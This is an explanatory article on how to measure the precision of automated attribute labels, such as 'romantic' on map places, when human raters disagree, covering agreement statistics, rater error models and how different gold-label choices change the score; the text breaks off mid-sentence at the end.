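# Measuring the precision of automated labels when human raters disagree

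## What precision assumes, and how much people disagree

Suppose an online map labels the Pont des Arts, a footbridge in Paris, "romantic". Tourists began fastening padlocks to its railings as a sign of love in late 2008, and had attached over a million by 2015, when the city set about removing them all. Plenty of visitors would agree with the label, but a resident who spent years complaining about the padlocks might not. It is hard to say whether the map is right, because no measurement of the bridge will settle their disagreement.

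Software labels places, films, online comments and the answers of AI systems with properties, or attributes, such as "kid friendly", "funny", "toxic" and "helpful". Evaluators usually judge these labels by their precision, the share that are correct. Precision is simple to calculate once somebody has supplied the correct answers. But people disagree about which items have an attribute like "romantic", so an evaluator must first decide how to handle that disagreement.

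### Four rates and one column of truth

Suppose software has labelled 100 of the 1,000 places on a map "romantic". Assume for now that every place either is romantic or is not, and that somebody knows which.

| | Truly romantic | Truly not romantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "romantic" | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not labelled | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

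- Precision is the share of labelled places that truly are romantic: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- The false discovery rate is the share of labelled places that are not: 10 of 100, or 10 percent. It always equals one minus precision.
- Recall is the share of truly romantic places that the software found: 90 of 150, or 60 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly unromantic places that got the label anyway: 10 of 850, or about 1.2 percent.

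People often confuse the false discovery rate with the false positive rate. *Constructing High Precision Knowledge Bases with Subjective and Factual Attributes* (Kobren, Barrio and colleagues, 2019), a study of the place labels in Google Maps, uses "false positive rate" to mean one minus precision, which is the false discovery rate. In that paper, a rate of 5 percent means that 95 of every 100 labels are right. On the invented map, a false positive rate of 5 percent in the standard sense would allow about 42 wrong labels alongside the 90 right ones, and precision would be 68 percent.

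All four rates depend on the column headings. Calculating precision and the false discovery rate requires a true answer for each of the 100 labelled places, while recall and the false positive rate require one for all 1,000. Search engine evaluation makes this requirement explicit. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) describes the standard method, in which every document counts as either relevant or nonrelevant to a given information need, and calls that decision the "gold standard or ground truth". Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge put the heading "THE TRUTH" over the same two columns. If the Pont des Arts is one of the 90 places in the top left cell and an evaluator moves it one cell to the right, precision drops to 89 percent, even though the map is unchanged. One bridge makes little difference, but a map full of disputed places has no single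 precision until somebody decides which column each place belongs in.

### Raters, gold labels and the yes rate

In practice, people supply the column headings. A rater is a person who says whether an item has an attribute, and each answer is a vote. Evaluators commonly reduce several votes to a gold label, the single answer per item that the evaluation treats as correct. For Google Maps, Kobren and colleagues took the majority answer of three vetted workers for each pair of place and attribute. A panel that splits two to one produces the same gold label as a unanimous panel, so the gold label does not record the disagreement.

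For many attributes this does little harm. The Google Maps study sorts its attributes into factual ones, such as "cash only", "has high chairs" and "wheelchair accessible", and subjective ones, such as "cozy", "bustling", "good view" and "kid friendly". A factual attribute can have a written test. According to *Manage your business attributes*, Google's help page for business owners, an owner should select "wheelchair-accessible entrance" only if the entrance is at least three feet or one metre wide and either has no steps or has a ramp over them. Two raters who disagree about a doorway can measure it to find out who is wrong, but they have no such test for "cozy".

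An alternative to giving an item a gold label is to record its yes rate, written θ, which is the fraction of a stated population that would say the item has the attribute. Kobren and colleagues define it as the fraction of surveyed users who believe this as the number of users surveyed grows without limit, and they model that fraction instead of a true-or-false label. They expect factual attributes to have yes rates near 0 or 1. An item is contested if its yes rate is far from both. For example, if 60 percent of visitors would call the Pont des Arts romantic, then θ = 0.6, which is a definite fact about the visitors even if the question of whether the bridge is romantic has no correct answer.

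The yes rate θ is defined for a particular population. Google put its questions to people who had recently been to a place, so the votes reflect what visitors think. Parisians who avoid the bridge in summer may have a lower yes rate. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profile Attributes With Confirmed By Percentages* (2025), Google now shows the line "Confirmed by X% of Y visitors" beside an attribute on some business listings. That percentage is the observed yes rate among those who answered, and it can be far from θ when Y is small.

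### How much people disagree about places and films

In *Loud and Trendy*, Santani and Gatica-Perez (2015) asked crowd workers in the United States to rate 300 popular cafes, restaurants and bars, 50 in each of six cities, on thirteen descriptions such as "romantic", "loud" and "trendy". The workers saw three photographs of a place, without learning which city it was in, and marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each description. Ten workers rated each place on each description.

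The study reports reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between places. The rest comes from raters scoring the same place differently. For "romantic", a very subjective word, the correlation was 0.82 across all six cities and between 0.80 and 0.86 in five of them. These figures are high partly because each score is the average of ten ratings, and averaging cancels out much of the difference between raters.

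A formula from 1910, the Spearman–Brown formula, connects the two levels. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater and Rₖ the reliability of the average of k raters, then

Rₖ = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

and, solved for the single rater,

R₁ = Rₖ / (k − (k − 1)·Rₖ).

With ten raters and a reliability of 0.8, R₁ = 0.8 / (10 − 7.2) ≈ 0.29. So less than a third of the variation in individual ratings reflects the place, and the rest reflects who rated it. An average of three such raters, the size of the Google panel, would have a reliability of about 0.55.

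The formula predicts real data well. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on a well-known set of 353 word pairs, with 13 raters judging how similar in meaning the words in each pair were. One rater had a reliability of 0.59 and the average of 13 had 0.95. When they repeated the exercise twice with new raters, the averages from the two repeats matched almost as closely, at 0.94. Wong and Paritosh advise researchers to publish both numbers, since the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the higher figure describes the data that people use. A reader who sees only the higher one can easily mistake a stable average for a shared opinion. If exactly half of all visitors find the bridge romantic, every large survey will find about 50 percent, even though the visitors are as divided as they can be.

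Reliability also depends on which items are in the sample. For "romantic", it was only 0.38 in Barcelona but 0.86 in Paris, although raters disagreed about equally in the two cities. In both, individual ratings scattered around each place's own average with a standard deviation of about 0.92 points on the five-point scale, a figure that can be calculated from the reliabilities and the spread of place averages that Santani and Gatica-Perez report. Reliability was lower in Barcelona because the venues there were more alike. Their averages had a standard deviation of 0.37 points, against 0.78 in Paris, so the same amount of disagreement was larger relative to the differences between venues.

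These figures probably overstate agreement on ambiance in general, because the thirteen descriptions were among those with the highest agreement out of 41 in an earlier study. Raters in that study visited 49 places in Austin, Texas, in person and answered on a three-point scale. Their agreement on "romantic" was 0.63.

Descriptions of films cover a wider range of attributes. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, collected 60 descriptions that people had used in conversation about films. Each rater was given a reference film and usually ten others, all of which they had seen, and sorted the others into "less", "about the same" and "more" of the attribute than the reference. Among pairs of films that several people had ranked on the same attribute, agreement was 0.949 for "funny", 0.885 for "romantic" and 0.766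 for "overrated".

Under the study's formula, two raters who contradict each other on a pair of films still get an agreement score of 0.5, so two raters who flipped coins would average about 0.75. Agreement on "overrated" is therefore hardly better than chance. If we treat every film pair as judged by just two people, as most were, the scores imply that raters contradicted each other on roughly 10 percent of comparisons for "funny", 23 percent for "romantic" and 47 percent for "overrated".

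The raters judged which of two films was funnier, and people can agree on that while drawing the line for "funny" in different places. Balog and colleagues note that people bring different norms and thresholds to such words. Anyone who wants to publish labels therefore can't infer from high agreement on the order of films how many people would accept the bare label "funny" on a film in the middle of the order.

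### Kappa, and what it corrects for

The coin-flipping problem is a general one. If two raters each answer "not romantic" for nine places in ten, and pay no attention to the places at all, they will still agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa statistics take this out. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but handed them out independently. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. If the two raters in the example agreed on 90 percent of places, kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels: pₒ becomes the average share of rater pairs who agree on an item, and pₑ the sum of the squared shares of each answer in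 the whole set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook that sets out both formulas, describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable.

In *PlaceSeek*, Cui and Lou (2026) used Fleiss' kappa in a setting similar to that of the Paris bridge. Their system searches street-view images of Milan for outdoor places that fit a plain-language request, such as "a relaxing and comfortable public square". Five annotators judged 903 request-image pairs on a four-point scale, which Cui and Lou then reduced to match or no match. On whether the image had the requested physical features, kappa was 0.63 and all five annotators agreed on 64 percent of the pairs. On whether it had the right feel, kappa was 0.43 and all five agreed on 44 percent. If matches and non-matches were about equally common, those kappas would mean that two randomly chosen annotators agreed on about 82 percent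 of pairs for physical features and 72 percent for feel.

Cui and Lou compute precision against the majority vote of these same five people, and report that 88 percent of the system's top five results were matches. That figure uses the annotators' judgments of overall match, on which at least one annotator dissented for nearly half of the 903 pairs. The system did worst on a request for "a romantic public square with a visible statue or sculpture", with a precision of 40 percent. Its results for that request scored well for physical features but poorly for feel. Cui and Lou attribute this to training data that covered six perceived qualities of streets, none of them romance. That is plausible, but the low score may also partly reflect annotators' different ideas of a romantic square.

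Values this low are common outside the study of places. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), on emotional stance in Chinese text, cites an average kappa of about 0.29 for GoEmotions, a dataset with 27 categories of emotion, and 0.19 to 0.33 in more recent work. Raters with expertise do not necessarily agree more. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), five people with experience in procurement sorted sentences into four categories of persuasion. Although they had agreed beforehand on what the categories meant, their kappa was only about 0.28. The paper attributes this to the task allowing only one category per sentence, when many sentences support more than one.

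Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. When nearly every answer is the same, the agreement expected by chance is already close to 100 percent, which leaves little for kappa to measure. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a form for checking hospital records, reports one item with 97 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.027. An attribute that few places have could produce the same pattern. The verbal grade given to a kappa value also depends on the scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, applies two published scales, and a value of 0.43 is "moderate" on one and "weak" on the other. These problems support the argument in *Surfacing the Unsaid* that a fixed pass mark such as 0.6 is too rigid for subjective tasks.

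### Why agreement does not make a gold label true

High reliability shows that raters gave similar answers. They may have done so because they all judged correctly, or because they shared a habit, an instruction or a misleading picture. In the indoor-places study, for example, "loud" had a reliability of 0.80, although the raters saw only photographs. They agreed about which places look loud, but a sound meter could show whether those places actually are.

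In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguists in training marked which sentences express an evaluation. On texts about politics, they agreed well with one another, with a kappa of at least 0.51, but less well with a trained linguist. The paper acknowledges that trainees can make similar decisions and still be inaccurate by the gold standard. No comparable expert exists for "romantic", so an error shared by all the raters would go unnoticed, if it could be called an error at all.

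Larger panels make a gold label more repeatable, but they don't reduce disagreement among raters. Suppose again that 60 percent of visitors call the Pont des Arts romantic. About 98 in 100 randomly chosen panels of 101 visitors will have a majority who say "yes". Two such panels will nearly always give the same gold label, even though 40 percent of visitors think it is wrong.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists three possible causes: an unclear task, several valid readings of the same item, or inconsistent raters. Any of these could produce a kappa of 0.43. An evaluator would rewrite the question in the first case, keep the spread of answers in the second, and find more careful raters in the third.

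## Deciding whether disagreement is error or opinion

Suppose three of five visitors say a café has an attribute and two say it does not. If the attribute is "wheelchair-accessible entrance", at least two of the five are wrong. If it is "romantic", all five may have correctly reported their own impressions. The same split in votes therefore needs different treatment depending on the attribute.

An evaluator who treats disagreement as error assumes that votes are imperfect observations of a fact and tries to recover that fact. Treating it as opinion means accepting each vote as a valid judgment and measuring how the judgments are distributed. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that come from genuine disagreement, subjectivity or an item having several plausible answers.

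*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the meaning of the percentages depends on whether disagreement is error or opinion. Ninety percent of raters say that one post breaks an online forum's rules, and 60 percent say the same of another. If the disagreement is opinion, the first post is the worse violation. If it is error, both posts may break the rules equally, and the second is just harder to judge.

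Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that it is circular to use the amount of disagreement to decide whether it is error or opinion. People take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to explain the disagreement. The evaluator needs some other basis for the decision.

### Is there a true answer, and what does a mistake cost?

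Resnick and colleagues base the decision on two properties of the task. "Objectivity" means that each item has a correct answer, whoever is judging it. "Equanimity" means that a mistake does the same harm on a borderline item as on an obvious one. Together they form a decision tree:

| Does a true answer exist? | Do all mistakes cost the same? | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Score the software against each rater separately and average the scores |
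| Yes | No | The same, as a practical approximation |
| Yes | Yes, and the evaluator can get the true answers | Score against the true answers |
| Yes | Yes, but the evaluator cannot get them | No method has a theoretical justification |

Two people can classify disagreement on the same task differently. A tumour is either present or absent, and for the patient a missed tumour does the same harm whether it was easy or hard to see. The hospital, however, may face a heavier lawsuit for missing a tumour that 90 percent of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that only 60 percent would have caught. So the patient's advocate should score a scan-reading program against biopsies, while the hospital has a reason to score it against individual radiologists.

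Averaging over individual raters suits the hospital because it penalises obvious mistakes more than debatable ones. If 90 percent of radiologists see a tumour, a program that answers "no" agrees with 10 percent of them instead of 90 percent, a loss of 80 points. If 60 percent see it, the loss is 20 points. The first mistake may not actually be four times as bad for the hospital, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes could be weighted in other ways. They favour this weighting because an evaluator can measure it directly from the raters' votes.

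True answers are often expensive or slow to obtain, but an evaluator can usually get them for a sample of cases. Radiologists can wait for surgery or long-term follow-up, forecasters for the event, and fraud teams for the result of an investigation.

The last row of the table covers items that have a true answer nobody can observe. Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite panel of raters is guaranteed to give software the score that the true answers would. A larger panel can even do worse than a smaller one. In one case they construct, a single rater ranks two programs correctly and the majority vote of three raters reverses the order. They consider such settings uncommon, arguing that a truth nobody can observe is usually a matter of opinion, and that obvious mistakes usually do more harm than borderline ones. This is their judgment, not based on a count of cases, and exceptions are easy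 to find. Whether a reviewer ate at a restaurant is a fact, for example, but a website may be unable to check it. An evaluator in this position would do better to spend the budget on establishing the truth for a few items than on enlarging the panel.

### The error reading as a model

The standard model of the error reading comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true condition. Their model has three parts:

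- Each item has one true label, which nobody observes.
- Each label has a prevalence, the share of all items for which it is true.
- Each rater has an error table, which lists the probability of each reply for each true label.

With the prevalence and the error tables in hand, Bayes's rule gives the probability that an item's true label is "yes". If π is the prevalence of "yes", then

P(yes | votes) ∝ π × P(rater 1's vote | yes) × P(rater 2's vote | yes) × …

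and the same product with 1 − π and the "no" probabilities gives the weight of "no". Dividing by the sum of the two turns the weights into probabilities.

The error tables and the true labels each have to be worked out from the other. Dawid and Skene start from a guess at the true labels, then alternate between estimating the error tables and updating the labels. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla check five entrances for wheelchair access, and the starting guess for each entrance is its share of "yes" votes.

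| Entrance | Ana | Ben | Carla | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The starting guesses add up to 2.67 accessible entrances out of five, a prevalence of 0.53, which leaves 2.33 inaccessible. Ana said "yes" at entrances 1, 2 and 3, where the guesses add up to 2.33 accessible entrances and 0.67 inaccessible ones. She therefore recognised 2.33 of the 2.67 accessible entrances, or 87.5 percent, and wrongly approved 0.67 of the 2.33 inaccessible ones, or 29 percent. The same calculation gives Ben 62.5 percent recognised and 14 percent wrongly approved, and Carla 75 percent and 43 percent.

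The second half of the round applies these tables to the votes. At entrance 2, where only Carla said "no", the weight of "yes" is 0.533 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.073. The weight of "no" is 0.467 × 0.286 × 0.143 × 0.571 = 0.011. The probability that the entrance is accessible is therefore 0.073 / 0.084, or 0.87. At entrance 3, where only Ben said "no", that probability is 0.73.

Both entrances had two votes to one, so a majority vote would treat them alike. The model gives them different probabilities because Ben rarely approves a bad entrance and Carla often does, which makes Ben's "yes" better evidence than hers. The next round would recalculate the tables from the new probabilities, and the rounds would continue until the numbers stop changing. Five entrances are far too few to learn any rater's habits, but the calculation is the same for five thousand.

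The model's most probable label can also differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, where 20 percent of items are A and the rest are B. Two raters label an item A and a third labels it B. The first two mislabel 40 and 30 percent of B items as A, while the third mislabels only 10 percent of A items as B. Under the model, the probability that the item is A is 0.11.

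A rater who replies without looking has no effect on the result, because the replies are equally likely whichever label is true. A rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the model reverses the wrong rater's answers. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters are always wrong, the model can't determine which answers to reverse.

The method needs at least three raters. Two raters answering yes or no can produce four combinations of votes, which give only three independent frequencies. The model has five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each rater. Three raters produce eight combinations, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers, using a series of patients whom three radiologists examined independently.

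The counting works only if raters make their mistakes independently. If all three have seen a photograph of the ramp at a café's back door, they may all approve a front door that has steps. Their agreement would then raise the model's estimate of their accuracy.

### A score of 90 percent against imperfect labels

Shared mistakes can also make a flawed program score as well as a perfect one when the evaluator scores both against the raters' labels. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 90 percent of the labels are right. Among 100 items, a perfect program matches the 90 correct labels and scores 90 percent. A program that repeats the raters' ten mistakes and makes ten others matches the ten wrong labels and 80 of the correct ones, so it also scores 90 percent, although its true accuracy is 80 percent.

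If the raters mislabel 10 of 100 items, and the program makes x mistakes and shares s of them with the raters, the program disagrees with the labels on (10 − s) + (x − s) items. A score of 90 percent means ten disagreements, so x = 2s. The program is perfect if it shares none of the raters' mistakes, wrong on 20 items if it shares all ten, and somewhere in between if it shares some. The score can't show which case holds, however carefully the evaluator has measured the raters' error rate.

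Some published corrections get around this by assuming that the program's mistakes are independent of the raters'. In this example, independence would mean that the program shares a tenth of its mistakes with the raters. That fits x = 2s only if the program makes no mistakes, so the evaluator would conclude that it was perfect. Resnick and colleagues consider the assumption unsafe, because software may rely on different features of an item than people do. It looks especially unsafe for a program trained on labels from the same raters, because the program may have learned their mistakes.

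### When a coherent minority looks incompetent

Suppose the attribute is "romantic" and that four in five raters are tourists and one in five are Parisians. The groups agree about 60 places out of 100 and disagree about the 40 most crowded. Each Parisian answers honestly and would give the same answer tomorrow. But Dawid and Skene's model allows only one true label per place, and it will usually choose the tourists' label because there are more of them. The Parisians' error tables will show mistakes on about 40 percent of places, and the model will give their votes little weight everywhere, including at places where a Parisian's view might be worth having. If the Parisians disagreed with the tourists about every place, the model would reverse their answers and count a Parisian "no" as evidence that a place is romantic.

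Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured this effect by simulation. They created 150 artificial raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with five votes each. On some items the two groups held different true opinions, and raters sometimes answered at random. A plain majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods all recovered the majority's opinions well, but did worse on the minority's as the share of divisive items grew. Ivey and colleagues warn that an evaluator using such methods could mistake good raters for poor ones.

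In the NUTMEG model, each item has a separate true label for each group, and raters either report their group's label or answer carelessly. In simulations, its estimates of each rater's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a common model with only one true label per item. NUTMEG still needs enough votes from the minority. When the minority made up 30 percent of raters, five votes per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92 percent accuracy, but when it made up 10 percent, even 15 votes were not enough to match that. This is partly because, if one rater in ten belongs to the minority, about 59 percent of random five-person panels and 21 percent of random 15-person panels will contain no minority rater.

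The evaluator also has to know which groups matter. Ivey and colleagues tried the model on real ratings, grouping raters by gender, age, race and education. It improved predictions of how each group would judge the politeness of a text, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. When they read the offensiveness examples, they found that people differed in ways unrelated to the groups, such as over whether swearing made an encouraging remark offensive. A model with one correct answer per group would still classify such differences as carelessness.

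Teams can also exclude minority opinions without using a model, by dropping the raters who disagree with the rest. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that standard agreement scores encourage this because dropping those raters raises the score. An evaluator who sees a high kappa should ask how many raters the team dropped and why, though clearer instructions can also raise kappa.

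### Asking the same rater twice

Showing raters the same item twice can help separate error from opinion, because a careless rater will often change the answer, while a rater with a settled opinion will repeat it. Researchers rarely use this check. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

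The paper proposes interpreting the two kinds of agreement together. If raters repeat their own answers but disagree with one another, they probably hold different opinions. If they neither repeat their answers nor agree with one another, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. If they repeat their answers and agree with one another, the item is straightforward. Raters should rarely agree with one another but not with their own earlier answers. If this happens, the cause might be a systematic error or a change in public attitudes between the two rounds.

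Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier raters had disagreed on all of these items. The workers labelled the same items again two weeks later. On average, they matched their own earlier answers 74.2 percent of the time and one another's answers 66.7 percent of the time.

Two workers differed on about 33 percent of items, and one worker differed from their own earlier answer on about 26 percent. If each worker has a fixed chance of giving each answer to an item, and answers independently each time, inconsistency accounts for roughly three quarters of the disagreement between workers, and lasting differences between them account for the rest. Lasting differences made up about a fifth of the disagreement on offensive language and a third on whether one sentence follows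 from another. One would expect the reverse if judging offence were the more subjective task.

An attempt to check the scheme failed. Two researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their agreement with each other was low, with scores between 0.02 and 0.47 on the four tasks. Their final verdicts were also not clearly related to the workers' consistency. With only 16 workers and 50 items per task, it is hard to say whether the scheme is wrong or the researchers' verdicts were a poor standard to test it against.

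Other raters are far more consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar pairs of AI responses were. They agreed only weakly on similarity of meaning, with a score of 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ordered scales. Yet individual raters gave stable answers when they saw the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Differences of opinion would produce this pattern, but so would each rater settling on a different understanding of "similar in meaning". In that case, the question needs better wording.

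Raters may also change their answers for reasons other than carelessness. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Perhaps both had come to understand the task better, and their second scores were improvements. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), Shvets describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. Much the same sequence of functions appeared both times but started one step earlier or later, a pattern that random carelessness would not produce.

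The result also depends on the delay between ratings. Raters may remember their answers if the repeat comes too soon, and in earlier experiments reviewed in *Consistency is Key*, consistency fell as the gap grew. Repeats take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning that raters can become careless and distracted and lower their standards as they tire during repeats.

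### Asking for reasons

A rater's reason for choosing a label can reveal a mistake that would not be clear from the label alone. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses reasons to look for such mistakes. Four raters decided, for each of 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four read all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

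Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if, in a second round, none of the raters who chose it still accepts their own reason for it. One item pairs the statement that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater had decided that the claim followed from the statement, another that it contradicted the statement, and two that it did neither. In the second round, the first two raters rejected their own reasons, leaving only the label "neither".

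Raters stood by 89 percent of the reasons they had given for their labels. Removing the labels whose reasons their own writers had rejected raised agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of different labels per sentence pair fell from about 1.76 to 1.5, so most of the variety remained. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three raters accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. But that filter removes unpopular answers by design, so some increase was inevitable. It could also discard a sound minority view, which is a good reason to define errors by the raters' own second thoughts.

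Peers and authors do not always reject the same labels. In the newspaper example, two of the other three raters accepted the reason for "contradiction" that its writer had abandoned. The writer may have been wrong to abandon it. All four had just read one another's reasons, and a rater may drop a defensible answer because three colleagues answered differently.

Raters' reasons can also reveal disagreement that their labels don't show. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) found that in about 13 percent of cases, raters gave the same label but understood the text differently. Similarly, two people might both call a bar romantic, one because it has candles and the other because they met their partner there.

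The procedure is slow. Each rater in the VariErr study spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to about 20 minutes of work per sentence pair. For a map with thousands of places, an evaluator would have time to apply it only to a sample.

### Separating interpretation from inconsistency

A person can hold a settled opinion and still report it carelessly, so error and opinion often occur in the same set of votes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework that makes room for both. They start from the meaning that raters share and allow four things to move an individual vote away from it:

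- Interpretation is a rater's settled view of a particular item, such as a Parisian's view that padlocks have ruined the bridge.
- Item difficulty affects everybody, as with a candlelit bar that shows football on a large screen.
- Rater tendency carries over from item to item, as with someone who says "yes" to almost everything.
- Momentary inconsistency comes from tiredness, distraction and the like.

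Chew and colleagues tested the framework on the VariErr data, in which each of the four raters had judged the reasons all four gave for their labels. They model the log-odds that a judge accepts a label as a sum of effects for the item, the rater who wrote the label, the judge, and the pair of writer and judge. If the item effects vary most, some items are hard for everyone and a single truth is plausible. If the effects of writers and pairs vary most, certain people understand each other better than others, which points towards individual truths.

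The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for judge-writer pairs and 0.02 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to individual truths than to a shared one, but these figures alone support that only weakly. Judges vary the most, and some may simply be stricter without interpreting any sentence differently. The variance for items is about four times that for pairs. In four of the 16 pairs, raters also judged their own work, and a habit of approving one's own reasons would add to the variance among pairs even if everybody interpreted the sentences in the same way.

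Chew and colleagues' second argument compares two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, error rates were fairly similar across raters and varied more across items. They varied greatly across raters, and hardly at all across items, when an error meant rejecting one's own earlier reason. This could mean people apply stable personal standards, or that some raters are more willing than others to admit a mistake. Having a larger group of raters answer the same items several times would help to separate these explanations. Chew and colleagues describe the method as "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation, and note that two raters may agree consistently because they share a crude shortcut or learned from the same examples.

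### What consistency cannot establish

If the Parisians passed every test by repeating their answers a month later, standing by their reasons and accepting one another's, that would show that they share a settled view, but not that the view is valid. A group of raters who believed that one small step does not matter to a wheelchair user would pass the same tests, and their labels for entrances would still be wrong. Changing one's mind also does not show that there was a fact to be mistaken about, since a visitor may find the bridge romantic at dusk but not at noon.

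Google's written rule determines whether disagreement about entrances is error. For other attributes, someone has to decide whether an outside standard exists. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a platform that bans "dehumanizing" posts. If the platform holds that its policy gives every post one correct answer, a split panel means only that the post is hard to judge. If it instead treats the policy as general guidance, a post that 60 percent of raters find dehumanizing is somewhat dehumanizing. The raters' votes are compatible with both positions, so the platform has to choose.

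To help decide whether a disagreement is error or opinion, an evaluator can ask what would convince a rater that they were wrong about the attribute. This is easy to answer for "has high chairs" and hard for "cozy". "Kid friendly" falls in between, so it may be best to split it by checking for high chairs and changing tables, and separately asking parents whether they felt welcome. The checks give a true-or-false label for each facility, and the parents' answers give the share who said yes.

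## How the choice of correct answer changes the score

An evaluator who accepts that raters' disagreement about "romantic" is a matter of opinion still has to mark each label right or wrong before calculating precision. Several reasonable ways of doing this can give the same labels very different scores.

This example uses the invented map again, with its 100 places labelled "romantic", but no longer assumes that every place either is romantic or is not. Instead, it assumes that 40 of the labelled places have a yes rate of 0.95, so nearly every visitor would call them romantic. Another 40 have a yes rate of 0.66, and the last 20 have a yes rate of 0.40. Nobody would know these figures exactly in practice, but assuming them lets us see how each way of marking affects the score.

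### Five scores for one list

| What counts as correct | Correct among 40 places at 0.95 | Correct among 40 places at 0.66 | Correct among 20 places at 0.40 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yes rate is at least 0.9 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One randomly chosen visitor says yes | 38 | 26.4 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Most of a random panel of three say yes | 39.7 | 29.3 | 7.0 | 0.76 |
| Most of the population would say yes | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.80 |
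| All of a panel of three say yes, and places with split panels drop out | 34.3 of 34.3 | 11.5 of 13.1 | 1.3 of 5.6 | 0.89 |

The fractions are averages over many possible choices of visitors. For example, if the evaluator asks one visitor about each place, the expected number of "yes" votes is 40 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.66 + 20 × 0.40 = 72.4.

For a place with a yes rate of θ, a panel of three has a "yes" majority if all three visitors say yes, which has probability θ³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3θ²(1 − θ). At a yes rate of 0.66, the total probability is 0.287 + 0.444, or about 0.73. It is 0.99 at a yes rate of 0.95 and 0.35 at 0.40. About seven of the 20 places at 0.40 would get the gold label "romantic" even though most visitors do not find them romantic, and about 11 of the 40 places at 0.66 would not get it even though most visitors do. The expected number of places with the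 gold label "romantic" is 76.

If the evaluator could ask the whole population, all 80 places with a yes rate above one half would count as correct. The Google Maps study's cut-off, a yes rate of 0.66, gives the same result here.

The score is highest when the evaluator drops places with split panels as unreliable. Panels of three would unanimously say yes to about 47 of the 100 places and no to about six, leaving about 47 to be dropped. Precision is then 47 out of 53, or 0.89. The filter keeps 86 percent of the places at 0.95 but only 33 percent of those at 0.66 and 28 percent of those at 0.40, so it mostly removes the places where the software's labels are hardest to defend.

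All five figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 0.40 is the relevant figure for someone who wants a label that hardly anyone would dispute. A visitor who picks a place from the list at random has a 72 percent chance of agreeing with its label. If a report gives only "89 percent precision", readers can't tell which of these quantities the figure is.

### Precision against one rater is the average yes rate

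The score against one random rater has a simple interpretation. Let n be the number of labelled places, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the rater asked about place i says yes and 0 otherwise. Then

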